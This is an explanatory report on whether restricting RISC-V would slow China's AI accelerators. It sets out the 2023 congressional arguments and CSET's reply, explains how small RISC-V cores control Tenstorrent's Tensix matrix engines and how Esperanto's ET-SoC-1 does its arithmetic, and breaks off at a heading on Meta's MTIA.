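# Would restricting RISC-V constrain China's development of AI accelerators?

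## Instruction sets, AI accelerators and the case for a restriction

RISC-V (pronounced "risk five") is an open instruction set, a published definition of the commands a processor executes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created it in 2010, and anyone may build a processor that uses it without paying a licence fee. RISC-V International, the non-profit that maintains it, moved from the United States to Switzerland around the start of 2020, partly to shield its work from trade disputes.

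An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU or a Huawei Ascend processor, is a chip built mainly to do the matrix and vector arithmetic of neural networks. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China since October 2022. In 2023 a group of lawmakers asked the government to also restrict American work on RISC-V with China, citing a Chinese AI chip firm among their reasons. Whether such a restriction would slow China's development of accelerators depends on what the instruction set does inside these chips, how hard it would be to replace, and whether some other shortage already limits production.

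### What an instruction set defines

A processor works through a program as a long list of very small commands, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another place in the list if two values are equal. The instruction set (or instruction set architecture, ISA) defines which commands exist, what each one does, and which pattern of bits represents it. The basic 32-bit version of RISC-V has 40 instructions, according to RISC-V International's *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1*. They work on 32 registers, the small storage slots inside the processor that hold the numbers in use.

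One of the 40 adds two registers. A programmer writes it in assembly, the human-readable form, as `add a0, a0, a1`: add the contents of registers a0 and a1 and put the sum in a0. The processor receives the same command as 32 bits:

`0000000 01011 01010 000 01010 0110011`

Lecture notes from the University of San Francisco, *RISC-V Machine Code* (2026), take the pattern apart field by field.

| Bits | Meaning |
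|---|---|
| 0000000 | Add, as opposed to subtract or multiply |
| 01011 | Second input: register 11, which programmers call a1 |
| 01010 | First input: register 10, or a0 |
| 000 | Selects the operation, together with the leftmost field |
| 01010 | Destination: register 10, or a0 |
| 0110011 | An operation between registers |

Changing the leftmost field to 0100000 makes the processor subtract, and changing it to 0000001 makes it multiply, provided that the designer has included the optional extension that contains multiplication. RISC-V also leaves room for private commands. The opcode tables that Five EmbedDev reproduces from the manual include two codes, custom-0 and custom-1, that future standard extensions will avoid. A company can give them any meaning, such as "start the matrix engine".

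These bits don't determine how the processor performs the addition. Intel's x86 and the instruction set of the British company Arm also have add instructions, with different bit patterns, and the circuit that does the adding can be the same in all three.

Much of the argument over RISC-V conflates four things. One is the specification, a document that RISC-V International's *Introduction* to the manual describes as a "software-visible interface to a wide variety of implementations". Anyone who has downloaded it can keep using it.

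A core design is a circuit that carries out the specification, and it is expensive to engineer. Two cores can run exactly the same instructions at very different speeds. Some designs are open source, some companies keep theirs in-house, and others sell licences. *Sustaining Standards Leadership* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that SiFive and Tenstorrent both sell licences. These designs contain the valuable secrets, which firms do not have to disclose to help write the standard.

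The software tools translate what programmers write into bits that the core executes. In an example from the University of North Carolina's course slides, *RISC-V ASSEMBLY!* (2025), a function that returns a + b + 3 becomes three instructions: an add, an add with the constant 3, and a return. A working computer needs a compiler to do this for millions of lines of code, plus libraries and an operating system. Sujai Shivakumar and Julie Heng explain in CSIS's *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development* (2024) that designers of general-purpose processors usually adopt an established instruction set, partly for compatibility with existing software.

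The finished chip comes last. A foundry manufactures it from a complete design, and a RISC-V core may take up a small part of it. A company that has lost access to Nvidia's accelerators cannot train a model on a specification. It still needs a core design, much other circuitry, software, a foundry and memory. The distinction between a specification and a chip is easy to miss, and an opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) missed it in arguing that "Chinese firms can simply turn to RISC-V designs" when Washington restricts advanced chips.

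### The parts of an AI accelerator

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is matrix multiplication, so an accelerator's main unit is a matrix engine, which does only that. A vector unit applies one operation to many numbers at once and handles steps such as activation functions and normalisation. Control cores issue commands and schedule the movement of data but do little of the arithmetic.

Each "AI Core" in Huawei's Ascend chips contains one matrix unit and two vector units, according to *NeutronSparse* (2026), a paper on running sparse matrix multiplication on those chips. The matrix unit multiplies two 16-by-16 blocks of 16-bit numbers in every clock cycle, which takes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiplications, each followed by an addition. Each vector unit works on 128 such numbers per cycle, so the two together handle 256, whereas the ordinary add instruction shown above produces one sum.

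Each side of the Ascend core also has a scalar unit, a small processor that handles one value at a time and sends out instructions. In earlier versions, both sides shared a single scalar control path. The chip also has general-purpose processors. *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026) lists a "Control CPU" and an "AI CPU" separately from the units that do most of the computing. Amazon's first-generation Trainium chip has a similar design. *Axon* (2026) describes its tensor engine for matrices, vector engine, scalar engine and general-purpose engine, which can all run in parallel.

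These units need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the accelerator, holds the model's numbers, and a much smaller on-chip memory holds the data the engines are currently using. As *QUILT* (2026) describes, software therefore cuts the matrices in a large multiplication into tiles small enough for the on-chip memory. A data-movement engine copies a tile in from HBM, and the matrix engine multiplies it. The vector unit then processes the result while the next tile is being copied, and the matrix engine sits idle if that tile arrives late.

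Large models need many accelerators working as one system, joined by links (the interconnect) that carry partial results between chips. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (2025) lists Nvidia's Blackwell generation as having 192 gigabytes of HBM that delivers 8 terabytes per second, and links that carry 1.8 terabytes per second.

The accelerator receives its work from a separate host processor, a general-purpose CPU that runs the operating system. The two usually communicate over PCIe, the standard connection for add-in hardware. *DABench-LLM* (2026) shows this arrangement in an accelerator from the American company SambaNova.

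An instruction set can matter in three of these places: the control cores, the vector units and the host processor. A matrix engine takes commands from a program, but its multiplying circuits are the same whichever instruction set delivers them. HBM and the links between chips don't execute programs of this kind. An accelerator that "uses RISC-V" may therefore rely on it a little or a lot. The phrase might refer to one tiny controller that starts the chip, to the small cores that direct all the work, as in Tenstorrent's products, or to cores that do the arithmetic with vector extensions. RISC-V International expects many programmable accelerators to be RISC-V cores with specialised extensions or attached units, but this is a hope for the standard rather than evidence about the chips on sale.

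### The lawmakers' argument of 2023

The demand for a restriction became public in October 2023, when Reuters published statements from members of Congress in a story by Stephen Nellis and Max A. Cherney, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard ran as *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground*. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the Chinese Communist Party of "abusing RISC-V to get around U.S. dominance of the intellectual property" behind chip design. Senator Marco Rubio warned that without broader export controls "China will one day surpass us as the global leader in chip design". Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House select committee on China, wanted to require any American person or company to get an export licence before engaging with Chinese entities on RISC-V.

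On 1 November, Rubio and members of the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The letter had 18 signatories, five of them Democrats, according to Firstpost. They too proposed a licence requirement. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer and former Commerce official, told Reuters that existing chip rules could help provide a legal framework.

The signatories were worried about Chinese chip design in general, and they did not set out a step-by-step case about accelerators. Put as strongly as their words allow, that case needs four premises:

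1. Chinese AI accelerators depend on RISC-V.
2. An American restriction would deny it to the people who design them.
3. Those designers have no cheap substitute.
4. Nothing scarcer already limits Chinese accelerators.

The letter's one example of dependence is Biren, a Chinese AI chip company on the US trade blacklist known as the Entity List, which was "reportedly working with RISC-V technology". The lawmakers took this from a 2022 think-tank paper and did not specify which part of Biren's chips was involved. They also cited a report that China accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022. That figure provides almost no information about accelerators, because it covers chips of every kind and most early uses of RISC-V were in embedded systems, the small controllers inside other devices.

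The lawmakers' argument that a restriction would deny China technology was stronger than their critics sometimes allowed. Nobody can withdraw the published instruction set, but much of the work on RISC-V, they wrote, "is said to involve U.S. semiconductor engineering talent", and a licence rule can cover American engineers and companies. Kevin Krewell, who analyses processors at TIRIAS Research, told The China Project in *U.S. restriction on Chinese use of open-source microchip tech* (2023) that the instruction set was free to anybody in China, but that the US government could stop a company like SiFive "from licensing high-performance cores to China". On this reading, the restriction would cut off future American contributions of core designs, new extensions and improvements to the tools. Its effect would depend on how much Chinese firms still needed them.

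The claim about substitutes depends on who owns the alternatives. The lawmakers argued that Western firms' dominance of chip design made it "a chokepoint that the United States has leveraged", as quoted in the committee's release, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Safeguarding American Chip Design* (2023). The China Project reported that export controls had already stopped Arm from selling certain high-end designs to Chinese firms. A company without access to Arm, x86 or RISC-V would have to define its own instruction set and write its own tools. Serge Leef, a programme manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, suggested in a remark quoted by CSIS that RISC-V might spare China "20 years of engineering". The argument is more persuasive for a host processor, which must run an operating system and large amounts of other people's software, than for a control core that runs a small program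 written by the chip's maker.

The lawmakers never mentioned the last premise, yet the conclusion fails without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foundries can supply China with a million accelerator dies in a year and memory makers can supply enough HBM for 600,000. Memory is then the binding constraint, the input that limits output, and China can make only 600,000 accelerators. Making a control core somewhat more expensive to design would not change that total. Production also does not use up an instruction set as it does memory, since one design serves for every copy of the chip. A restriction could still do harm by delaying a new design until after the dies and memory for it were available, or by forcing designers to accept a slower chip. If each of the 600,000 accelerators did 5 per cent less work, China would lose 5 per cent of the computing power. The case for a restriction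 depends on showing such a delay or loss of performance, and the texts of 2023 contain no argument for either.

### CSET's reply

Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, answered the letter in January 2024 with *RISC-V: What it is and Why it Matters*. Feldgoise's main objection was that the export controls were aimed at specialised AI chips, which typically rely on an instruction set that the company has developed in-house, as Nvidia's and AMD's do. RISC-V was an option for general-purpose processors. It was therefore hard to see how it could undermine controls on AI chips, and Feldgoise concluded that "RISC-V doesn't present a threat, yet".

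The "yet" referred to CPUs. Feldgoise expected ordinary processors to get faster while the performance threshold in the export controls stayed the same, so the controls would eventually cover CPUs too. A free instruction set would then help China design its own. In August 2024, CSET found that a few recent high-performance processors, including Tesla's D1 and three models of Tachyum's Prodigy, might already need a full licence for export to China.

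Feldgoise also doubted that a restriction would deny China much. Work on the standard would probably continue without American firms, which would lose their influence over it. Start-ups might leave the United States to stay involved.

The claim about in-house instruction sets is right about Nvidia's main computing cores but incomplete for the whole chip. CSIS notes that Nvidia began replacing its proprietary microcontrollers with RISC-V ones in 2015. By October 2024 it had developed at least three such cores and expected to ship a billion of them across its products. The same GPU can thus use a proprietary instruction set for arithmetic and RISC-V for control tasks. A company can also switch its controllers to another instruction set without changing the one it uses for arithmetic, as Nvidia did, at least if it has Nvidia's resources and is free to choose the timing.

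A larger gap in the reply is that both of its examples of AI chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, are American. Chinese companies entered the business later, with less money and under export controls, and may have chosen differently. Neither the lawmakers nor Feldgoise examined the Chinese companies' chips individually. Because these texts date from 2023 and 2024, the following sections test the four premises against current evidence, beginning with what small RISC-V cores do inside an accelerator.

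## How small RISC-V cores control an accelerator: the Tenstorrent design

Tenstorrent licenses RISC-V core designs and sells AI accelerators. It publishes the accelerators' low-level documentation and most of their software, so outsiders can trace what each processor on the chip does. A chip contains hundreds of RISC-V processors, but they do almost none of the arithmetic. Instead, they issue commands to a much larger co-processor with its own instruction set. Research papers still routinely call the chip a "RISC-V accelerator". Tenstorrent's chips show how much this type of design depends on RISC-V, but Tenstorrent is not a Chinese company, so they don't show how many Chinese accelerators have a similar design.

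### Inside a Tensix core

Most of the chip is a grid of identical units called Tensix cores. (Some engineers call them Tensix tiles, but "tile" also means the 32-by-32 block of numbers that the cores work on.) A Wormhole chip has up to 80 Tensix cores and its successor, Blackhole, has up to 140, according to *A RISC-V Simulator for the Tenstorrent Tensix Architecture* (Brown and Arshad, 2026). Tenstorrent usually disables some cores to improve manufacturing yield, and the Blackhole that Brown and Arshad tested had 120.

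Each Tensix core has about 1.5 megabytes of local memory and a co-processor with four main parts. An unpacker copies numbers from local memory into registers, a matrix engine and a vector unit do the arithmetic, and a packer copies the results back. Two on-chip networks connect each Tensix core to the others and to the chip's main memory, which is GDDR6 graphics memory rather than HBM.

Five small RISC-V processors, which Tenstorrent calls baby cores, direct all of this. They implement the basic 32-bit instruction set plus the extension for integer multiplication and division. Tenstorrent's guide, *Exploring Tenstorrent as a RISC-V Assembly Programming Platform*, lists what they lack: floating-point hardware, caches, interrupts and an operating system. On Wormhole, each has only 2 or 4 kilobytes of private memory. The guide gives them these jobs:

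| Baby core | Usual job |
|---|---|
| BRISC | Commands the on-chip network to bring data in |
| TRISC0 | Commands the unpacker |
| TRISC1 | Commands the matrix engine and the vector unit |
| TRISC2 | Commands the packer |
| NCRISC | Commands the on-chip network to send results out |

This division of labour is partly a software convention. The engineer Pete Cawley explained in a blog post, *Tenstorrent Wormhole Series Part 7*, that any of the three TRISC cores can command any part of the co-processor. He said in *Tenstorrent Wormhole Series Part 8* that a full reference manual would replace the series. Tenstorrent now lists that manual, *tt-isa-documentation*, as authoritative.

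Blackhole also has 16 larger RISC-V cores in four groups of four. They can run Linux, but the chip's 752 baby cores cannot, according to ServeTheHome's *Tenstorrent Blackhole and Metalium For Standalone AI Processing*. The Linux patches that Stanley reviewed in *RISC-V: Add support for Tenstorrent Blackhole SoC* (2025) identify the larger cores as SiFive's X280 design. In its slides, *Tenstorrent High Performance Computers for HPC & AI*, Tenstorrent recommends such cores for code with many conditions and branches, and argues that putting them on the same die avoids the delay of communicating with the host processor. olofj's volunteer project *bhx* boots standard Linux images on them.

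Even with these larger cores, the chips still need a separate host. In *Libtt*, Moritz and Dong (2026) describe a software library that runs ordinary PyTorch and JAX programs on Tenstorrent chips. They tested four Blackhole chips in a workstation that had an AMD desktop processor as its host.

### One tile multiplication, from memory to result

Suppose an AI model needs the product of two tiles, A and B. Each tile takes up 2,048 bytes in the common 16-bit format BF16. The work proceeds in five steps.

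1. BRISC commands the network to copy A and B from the chip's main memory into a queue in local memory.
2. TRISC0 commands the unpacker to load them from the queue into the matrix engine's input registers.
3. TRISC1 issues the matrix instructions. The matrix engine multiplies A by B and adds up the products in an output register. If an activation function comes next, TRISC1 can direct the vector unit to apply it there.
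4. TRISC2 commands the packer to copy the result into a second queue in local memory.
5. NCRISC commands the network to send the result to main memory or to another Tensix core.

The five baby cores work on different tiles at the same time, so these steps overlap. Multiplying larger matrices requires summing many tile products, so the first three steps repeat, adding each product to the same output register, before the packer moves the sum.

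During these steps, the baby cores handle addresses and commands. The unpacker and packer read and write local memory directly, so the numbers in A and B never enter a baby core. Brown, Davies and Le Clair (2025) explain in *Exploring Fast Fourier Transforms on the Tenstorrent Wormhole* that this keeps the baby cores from becoming a bottleneck.

That bottleneck would be severe. The product has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries, and each is the sum of 32 multiplications, so computing it takes 32,768 multiply-accumulates. On Blackhole, Brown and Arshad measured about two clock cycles for a RISC-V multiplication and eight to fetch a value from local memory. A baby core would therefore spend about 65,000 cycles on the multiplications alone, and it could multiply only whole numbers.

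The matrix engine needs far fewer instructions. Each instruction multiplies an 8-by-16 block by a 16-by-16 block, which takes 2,048 multiply-accumulates (8 × 16 × 16), so 16 instructions complete the tile. Brown and Arshad measured just over one cycle per matrix instruction, or about 17 cycles for the whole product.

The count of sixteen is for a single pass, which uses only the leading bits of each number. According to Cawley's post, Wormhole's multipliers take 7 bits from one input and 5 from the other. One pass is enough for some 8-bit formats. BF16 needs four passes to use every bit, although Moritz and Dong note that two passes cover nearly all of them. The programmer chooses the number of passes, and more passes give greater precision but take longer.

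TRISC1 can send each matrix instruction to the co-processor with one RISC-V instruction, so one pass takes 16 RISC-V instructions, not counting any that prepare the matrix instructions. But TRISC1 executes at most one instruction per cycle, and the matrix engine can accept one per cycle. If TRISC1 issued every matrix instruction itself, it could not keep the engine fully supplied and also execute the instructions that control a loop. The co-processor therefore has "expanders", circuits that store a short sequence of co-processor instructions and replay them at one per cycle after a single trigger.

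| For one 32-by-32 tile product | Count |
|---|---|
| Multiply-accumulates | 32,768 |
| Matrix instructions, one pass | 16 |
| Matrix instructions, four passes | 64 |
| RISC-V instructions that issue one pass individually | 16 |
| RISC-V instructions that trigger a stored sequence | as few as 1 |

These figures exclude the unpacker and packer commands, the queue checks and the expander setup, which a program can spread over many tiles. A complete program therefore executes more RISC-V instructions than the table shows.

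### The co-processor's own instruction set

The 16 matrix instructions belong to an instruction set that Tenstorrent defined for the Tensix co-processor, not to RISC-V. There are two ways to send them to the co-processor. A baby core can write the instruction, a 32-bit number, to a special memory address, using the same kind of store instruction that would save any other number. Or the programmer can place the matrix instruction directly in the RISC-V program through a private extension that Tenstorrent calls `.ttinsn`.

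In the second route, the baby core distinguishes Tensix commands from RISC-V instructions by their last two bits. Every 32-bit RISC-V instruction ends in the bits 11, as the add instruction in the previous section does. An embedded Tensix command ends in a different pair, so the baby core forwards it to the co-processor, which executes it while the baby core continues with its own program.

The RISC-V standard does not define Tensix's matrix instructions. The vector unit also has its own instructions and does not use the RISC-V vector extension. The term "RISC-V accelerator" therefore accurately describes the controller but not the arithmetic, unlike in chips whose RISC-V cores do the calculations themselves. Even this chip fits Feldgoise's observation that AI chips typically rely on in-house instruction sets.

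The two instruction sets are loosely connected, because any processor that can store a 32-bit number at a chosen address could, in principle, send the same commands through the memory-write route. Replacing the baby cores would still require redesigning the circuits around them and recompiling their programs, but the matrix engine could stay the same.

### How fast the chips run, and what slows them down

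Small control cores can keep a matrix engine busy. In *Assessing Tenstorrent's RISC-V MatMul Acceleration Capabilities*, Pizzini Cavagna, Cesarini and Bartolini (2025) tested the Grayskull e75, a card from the generation before Wormhole with 96 Tensix cores. When multiplying two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices, the card reached 79 per cent of its theoretical peak of 55 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second. An Intel server processor and Nvidia's V100 and A100 GPUs reached comparable shares of their own peaks, although both GPUs were much faster in absolute terms. Moving from one Tensix core to 64 made large multiplications up to 56 times faster, so coordinating many controllers added little overhead.

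The 79 per cent figure depended on one of the matrices being small enough to fit into the Tensix cores' local memory, where the program distributed it in advance. Larger matrices did not fit, and the benefit mostly disappeared. The host also has to compile the baby cores' programs before the first run. This took 620 milliseconds for the multiplication itself, while running it on 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took less than 5 milliseconds. Later runs reuse the compiled program.

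Moving data may limit even the advertised peak speed. Cawley calculated that a Wormhole n150 card, with 72 usable Tensix cores, should reach 295 TFLOPs in an 8-bit format, but Tenstorrent advertises 262, which is 16/18 of that. Cawley suggested that this is because multiplying a tile takes 16 cycles while moving the data in or out takes 18.

When a language model writes text, main memory limits speed more than the matrix engine or its controllers do. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip must read nearly all of a conventional model's weights. Moritz and Dong ran the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on one Blackhole chip at 47 tokens per second. Their compressed format stores a weight in slightly more than one byte, so the chip was reading roughly 400 gigabytes per second, out of the 512 its memory can deliver. By this rough calculation, perfect control cores could raise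 the speed to about 60 tokens per second, and only faster memory or smaller weights could raise it further.

Some of the remaining loss does come from control. A model runs as a long series of small programs, and the chip has to send each one to the Tensix cores and start it. Moritz and Dong found that a program that only adds two tensors (arrays of numbers) takes about 5 microseconds when it runs on all 110 available Tensix cores, or 2 microseconds when it runs only on those with work to do. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B needs more than 1,000 programs per token on four chips. At those rates, 1,000 small programs would take 2 to 5 of the roughly 22 milliseconds that the chips spend on each token.

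Combining programs reduces this overhead. *Operator Fusion for LLM Inference on the Tensix Architecture* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team that included researchers from KylinSoft and China's National University of Defense Technology did this on Wormhole. They merged a normalisation step with the matrix multiplication that follows it, which kept the intermediate result in local memory and left one fewer program to schedule. This cut the running time of the attention part of the model by up to 37 per cent, but that of a whole layer by only 4 to 8 per cent.

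### When the control cores become the bottleneck

The baby cores' weakness is clearer in scientific programs, because many of them rearrange individual numbers between calculations. One example is the fast Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies. It combines neighbouring values in the first step, values two places apart in the next, then four places apart, and so on. Brown and colleagues ran one with 16,384 values on a single Wormhole Tensix core and used the two data-movement cores to put the values in the right order for each step.

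It took 14.4 milliseconds, compared with 1.85 on one core of an Intel Xeon processor. When the researchers switched off the reordering to measure how long it took, the program no longer computed a correct transform, but the time fell to 0.9 milliseconds. The arithmetic was thus faster than on the Xeon core, and about 94 per cent of the original time went on baby cores loading numbers and storing them elsewhere.

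Better programming brought the total down to 5.3 milliseconds on the same chip. The researchers split the data into chunks so that copying and calculation could overlap. They moved the copying to a scalar unit in the co-processor, widened the copies from 32 to 128 bits where they could, and reordered the data once per step instead of twice. The last change overflowed the 1,280 bytes that one baby core had for its variables, so they had to edit the memory layout by hand.

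Even then, the transform took almost three times as long as on the Xeon core. In a larger, two-dimensional test, 64 Tensix cores on a Wormhole card took 23.6 milliseconds and a 24-core Xeon took 10.2, but the Xeon drew so much more power that it used 3.6 times as much energy. One of the paper's authors works for Tenstorrent.

Piarulli and De Sensi (2026), in *Stencil Computations on Tenstorrent Wormhole*, moved such work from the baby cores to the host. Their program repeatedly replaced each point in a grid with the average of its four neighbours. At every iteration the host's CPU prepared the data, sent it to the card and collected the result. The better of their two versions took about three times as long as the CPU alone. On a 1,024-by-1,024 grid, 1,000 iterations took 1,376 milliseconds, of which the calculation on the card took 124. Most of the rest was a fixed start-up time of about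 a second. The other version used matrix multiplication and spent about 90 per cent of its time on the CPU, mainly converting data to and from tiles.

A third solution is to rearrange the data with the arithmetic hardware. Arshad and Brown (2026), in *Exploring spectral element methods on the Tenstorrent RISC-V accelerator*, adapted the main calculation of Nekbone, a test program based on fluid-dynamics software. The calculation multiplies many small matrices in three directions, and the third direction requires transposing the data (exchanging its rows and columns). They first transposed the data on the host. With 100,000 elements, the blocks into which the program divides the fluid, the third direction took 13 seconds, while the other two together took 55 milliseconds. The card averaged 6 billion floating-point operations per second (GFLOPS).

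Arshad and Brown then used the matrix engine's built-in transpose function, which kept the data on the card and left the baby cores to issue commands. Performance rose to 243 GFLOPS. A 24-core Xeon reached 162 GFLOPS while drawing six to seven times as much power, although it used more precise 32-bit numbers. The Xeon remained much faster on small problems. The card's 243 GFLOPS was also less than 0.2 per cent of its advertised 16-bit peak of 131 TFLOPS. Moving data from main memory into the Tensix cores was now the bottleneck.

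However, a program can run faster when the baby cores do some of the calculation. *Annotation-Driven Migration of CUDA Programs to Tenstorrent Blackhole* (Ohno and Takamaeda-Yamazaki, 2026) describes a compiler that lets the programmer choose which processor handles each operation. One of the test programs, a method for solving systems of equations, needs the reciprocal of a single number. A data-movement core can calculate it and distribute the result, whereas the co-processor would by default calculate reciprocals for a whole tile. The best combination of such choices was 4.2 times faster than the compiler's default. The same choice could speed up one program and slow down another, depending on which processor was already busy.

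### How good a control core has to be

The matrix multiplications that dominate AI models need only a simple control core. A 32-bit core that executes one instruction at a time, has a few kilobytes of private memory and handles only integers was enough to reach 79 per cent of peak performance. The core has to start programs quickly, keep the queues moving and issue commands on time, though the expanders do much of the work of issuing commands. A faster baby core would not speed up the delivery of weights from main memory.

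Control cores need to be more powerful when a program makes them handle individual numbers. Piarulli and De Sensi list weak support for such work among Wormhole's main limitations. A designer can use more powerful control cores, but the largest improvements in these studies came from moving the work to other hardware already on the chip. Moving it is easier for AI than for general scientific computing, because a chipmaker knows in advance most of the operations a language model will need.

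The gains of 2.7 times for the Fourier transform, 4.2 times for the equation solver and 40 times for Nekbone all came from new software on unchanged chips. To achieve them, programmers had to understand Tenstorrent's networks, queues, tile formats and co-processor commands, and little of that knowledge is specific to RISC-V. For Libtt, Moritz and Dong made nearly 400 patches to Tenstorrent's software, changing more than 50,000 lines, to make existing AI programs run correctly and fast. But for the RISC-V part they could include a copy of GCC, a free compiler that already supported the instruction set.

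## Accelerators in which RISC-V cores do the arithmetic

The ET-SoC-1, from the American start-up Esperanto, does all of its arithmetic in RISC-V cores, and Meta's MTIA accelerators do a small part of theirs there. The instruction set would be harder to replace in these designs than in Tenstorrent's Tensix cores, where the numbers in a matrix never enter a RISC-V processor. But the RISC-V standard defines only a small part of the arithmetic in the Esperanto and Meta designs, because both use custom instructions for matrix multiplication.

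### The standard vector extension

An ordinary RISC-V add instruction produces one sum. The vector extension, which RISC-V International ratified in 2021, adds 32 registers that each hold several numbers, and instructions that work on all of those numbers at once. The standard lets the chip designer choose the width of the registers. *Great Expectations* (Nassyr, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) points out that software for Intel's AVX extensions has to target a particular width. A RISC-V program instead looks up how many numbers the processor can take at once.

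Suppose a program multiplies each of 100 numbers, x, by a constant and adds the results to another 100 numbers, y. Matrix multiplication consists of many such steps. At the start, register a0 holds the count (100), a1 and a2 hold the memory addresses of x and y, and fa0 holds the constant.

```
loop:
  vsetvli   t0, a0, e32, m1, ta, ma  # t0 = how many to do now
  vle32.v   v1, (a1)                 # load that many of x
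  vle32.v   v2, (a2)                 # load that many of y
  vfmacc.vf v2, fa0, v1              # y = y + constant * x
  vse32.v   v2, (a2)                 # save the new y
  sub       a0, a0, t0               # count what is left
  slli      t1, t0, 2                # 4 bytes per number
  add       a1, a1, t1               # move along x
  add       a2, a2, t1               # move along y
  bnez      a0, loop                 # repeat if any are left
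```

The first instruction lets the same program run on registers of any width. If the registers are 512 bits wide, each holds 16 of these 32-bit numbers and the loop runs seven times. With 2,048-bit registers, it runs twice. SiFive described being able to use the same program as a main advantage of the extension, in a talk reported in ServeTheHome's *Update on RISC-V Standards and Adoption at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

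Support for vector instructions does not guarantee that a chip is fast. Nassyr and colleagues tested processors from several vendors, including the SiFive cores in Tenstorrent's Blackhole. Vector code ran much faster than code that handled one number at a time, but each chip had its own performance problems.

The multiply-add instruction in the loop does 16 multiplications if the registers are 512 bits wide. A Tensix matrix instruction does 2,048, although on less precise numbers. Vector instructions are well suited to activation functions and normalisation, but a chip that relied on them alone for matrix multiplication would spend far more of its time fetching and issuing instructions.

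### The unfinished matrix extensions

RISC-V International has been working on three matrix extensions and a smaller set of dot-product instructions. As of August 2026, it had ratified none of them.

| Proposal | Where the matrices are held | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-product instructions | Existing vector registers | Passed architecture review in November 2025 |
| Integrated (IME) | Existing vector registers, used as tiles | Draft |
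| Vector-matrix (VME) | Vector registers, plus new registers for the results | Group chartered in February 2026 |
| Attached (AME) | Separate matrix registers | Draft; group extended for a year in July 2026 |

The dates come from RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal* and *RISC-V Vote Status*, the latter of which lists no vote in 2026 to freeze or ratify a matrix extension. A specification has to pass through six stages, and the organization's *RISC-V Specs Under Development* says to assume that everything can change during development. For example, the AME group approved a package of instructions in September 2025 but recalled a vote on data types in December to look for a more flexible design.

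The proposals differ in how much new hardware they need. SemiWiki, a semiconductor news site, describes a dot-product instruction that does about 1,000 multiply-accumulates on 8-bit numbers if the vector registers are 1,024 bits wide. Neither this instruction nor IME adds registers. *Integrated matrix extension* (Moreira, 2026) is a full first draft of IME submitted for the RISC-V manual, and a patch by the developer imkiva to the free compiler LLVM labels IME's instructions experimental. VME adds registers, which allow higher performance but make it incompatible with IME.

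RISC-V International's *2026-02-04 TSC Meeting* (2026) records an argument that this incompatibility caused at a steering committee meeting. Guy Lemieux, an elected representative, worried that two similar extensions would split the software between them. Others replied that the designs were too different to merge easily, and Derek Hower of Qualcomm noted that RISC-V was already behind schedule on matrix extensions. The committee approved the separate VME group later that month.

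A company that wanted matrix instructions in a RISC-V chip during these years therefore had to invent its own or license somebody else's.

### ET-SoC-1: a thousand small processors

The ET-SoC-1 has 1,093 RISC-V cores and no separate matrix engine like the one in a Tensix core. Five of the cores have special functions, manufacturing defects may disable another 32, and the default firmware uses about 32. That leaves 1,024 small cores, called minions, for computation.

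The blog post *ET's Minions* divides the Minion cores' instructions into standard and custom ones. The standard ones are the 64-bit base instruction set and the extensions for integer multiplication, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, compressed instructions and control registers. The vector instructions and matrix commands are custom. The vector instructions work on eight 32-bit numbers at a time, in floating-point registers that Esperanto widened from 32 to 256 bits, and they resemble Intel's AVX more than the RISC-V vector extension.

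In *Zero to matmul with the ET-SoC-1*, a 2026 talk at the open-source software conference FOSDEM, the speaker multiplied two 512-by-512 matrices of 32-bit numbers and sped up the program in stages.

| Version | Instructions that do the arithmetic | Speed (GFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| One thread | Standard | 0.007 |
| 2,048 threads, two per core | Standard | 13.1 |
| Eight numbers at a time | Private vector | 104 |
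| Inputs in on-chip memory, larger blocks | Private vector | 2,940 |
| Matrix commands | Private matrix | 7,050 |
| Matrix commands, loading during arithmetic | Private matrix | 10,250 |

Switching from standard instructions to private vector instructions changed the program very little. The standard multiply-add is `fmadd.s f0, f1, f2, f0`, and the private one, `aif.fmadd.ps f0, f1, f2, f0`, does the same to eight pairs of numbers instead of one. But the speaker's ordinary RISC-V compiler did not support the private instructions, so the speaker had to write that part in assembly.

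Only one in seven instructions in the simple loop multiplied numbers. The rest loaded data, updated addresses, controlled the loop or worked around a hardware bug. Calculating a larger block of the result at once raised the share of multiplying instructions to 63 per cent. The share could not reach 100 per cent because each core issues at most one RISC-V instruction per cycle, and some instructions have to load data.

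The matrix commands avoid this limit. A program uses a standard instruction to write a 64-bit number to a special control register, and the core's tensor unit interprets that number as a command. One command can multiply two 16-by-16 blocks, which takes 4,096 multiply-accumulates. The tensor unit performs these operations eight at a time while the RISC-V part of the core prepares the next command. Using these commands, the chip reached about 96 per cent of its theoretical peak of 10.6 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOPS).

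The method resembles how a Tensix baby core sends commands, but the arithmetic happens inside the RISC-V core. For 32-bit numbers, the tensor unit uses the same multipliers as the vector instructions and adds up the results in the core's floating-point registers.

A standard multiply-add instruction handles one pair of numbers per cycle, while Esperanto's private ones handle eight, so a program using only standard instructions could reach at most one-eighth of the peak, or 1.3 TFLOPS. The gap is wider for 8-bit integers, because the tensor unit processes them eight times as fast as 32-bit numbers, using low-precision circuits that no RISC-V instruction can access directly. The chip thus depends heavily on its RISC-V cores, but most of what makes them useful for AI is Esperanto's own design.

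### MTIA: vector cores beside a matrix engine

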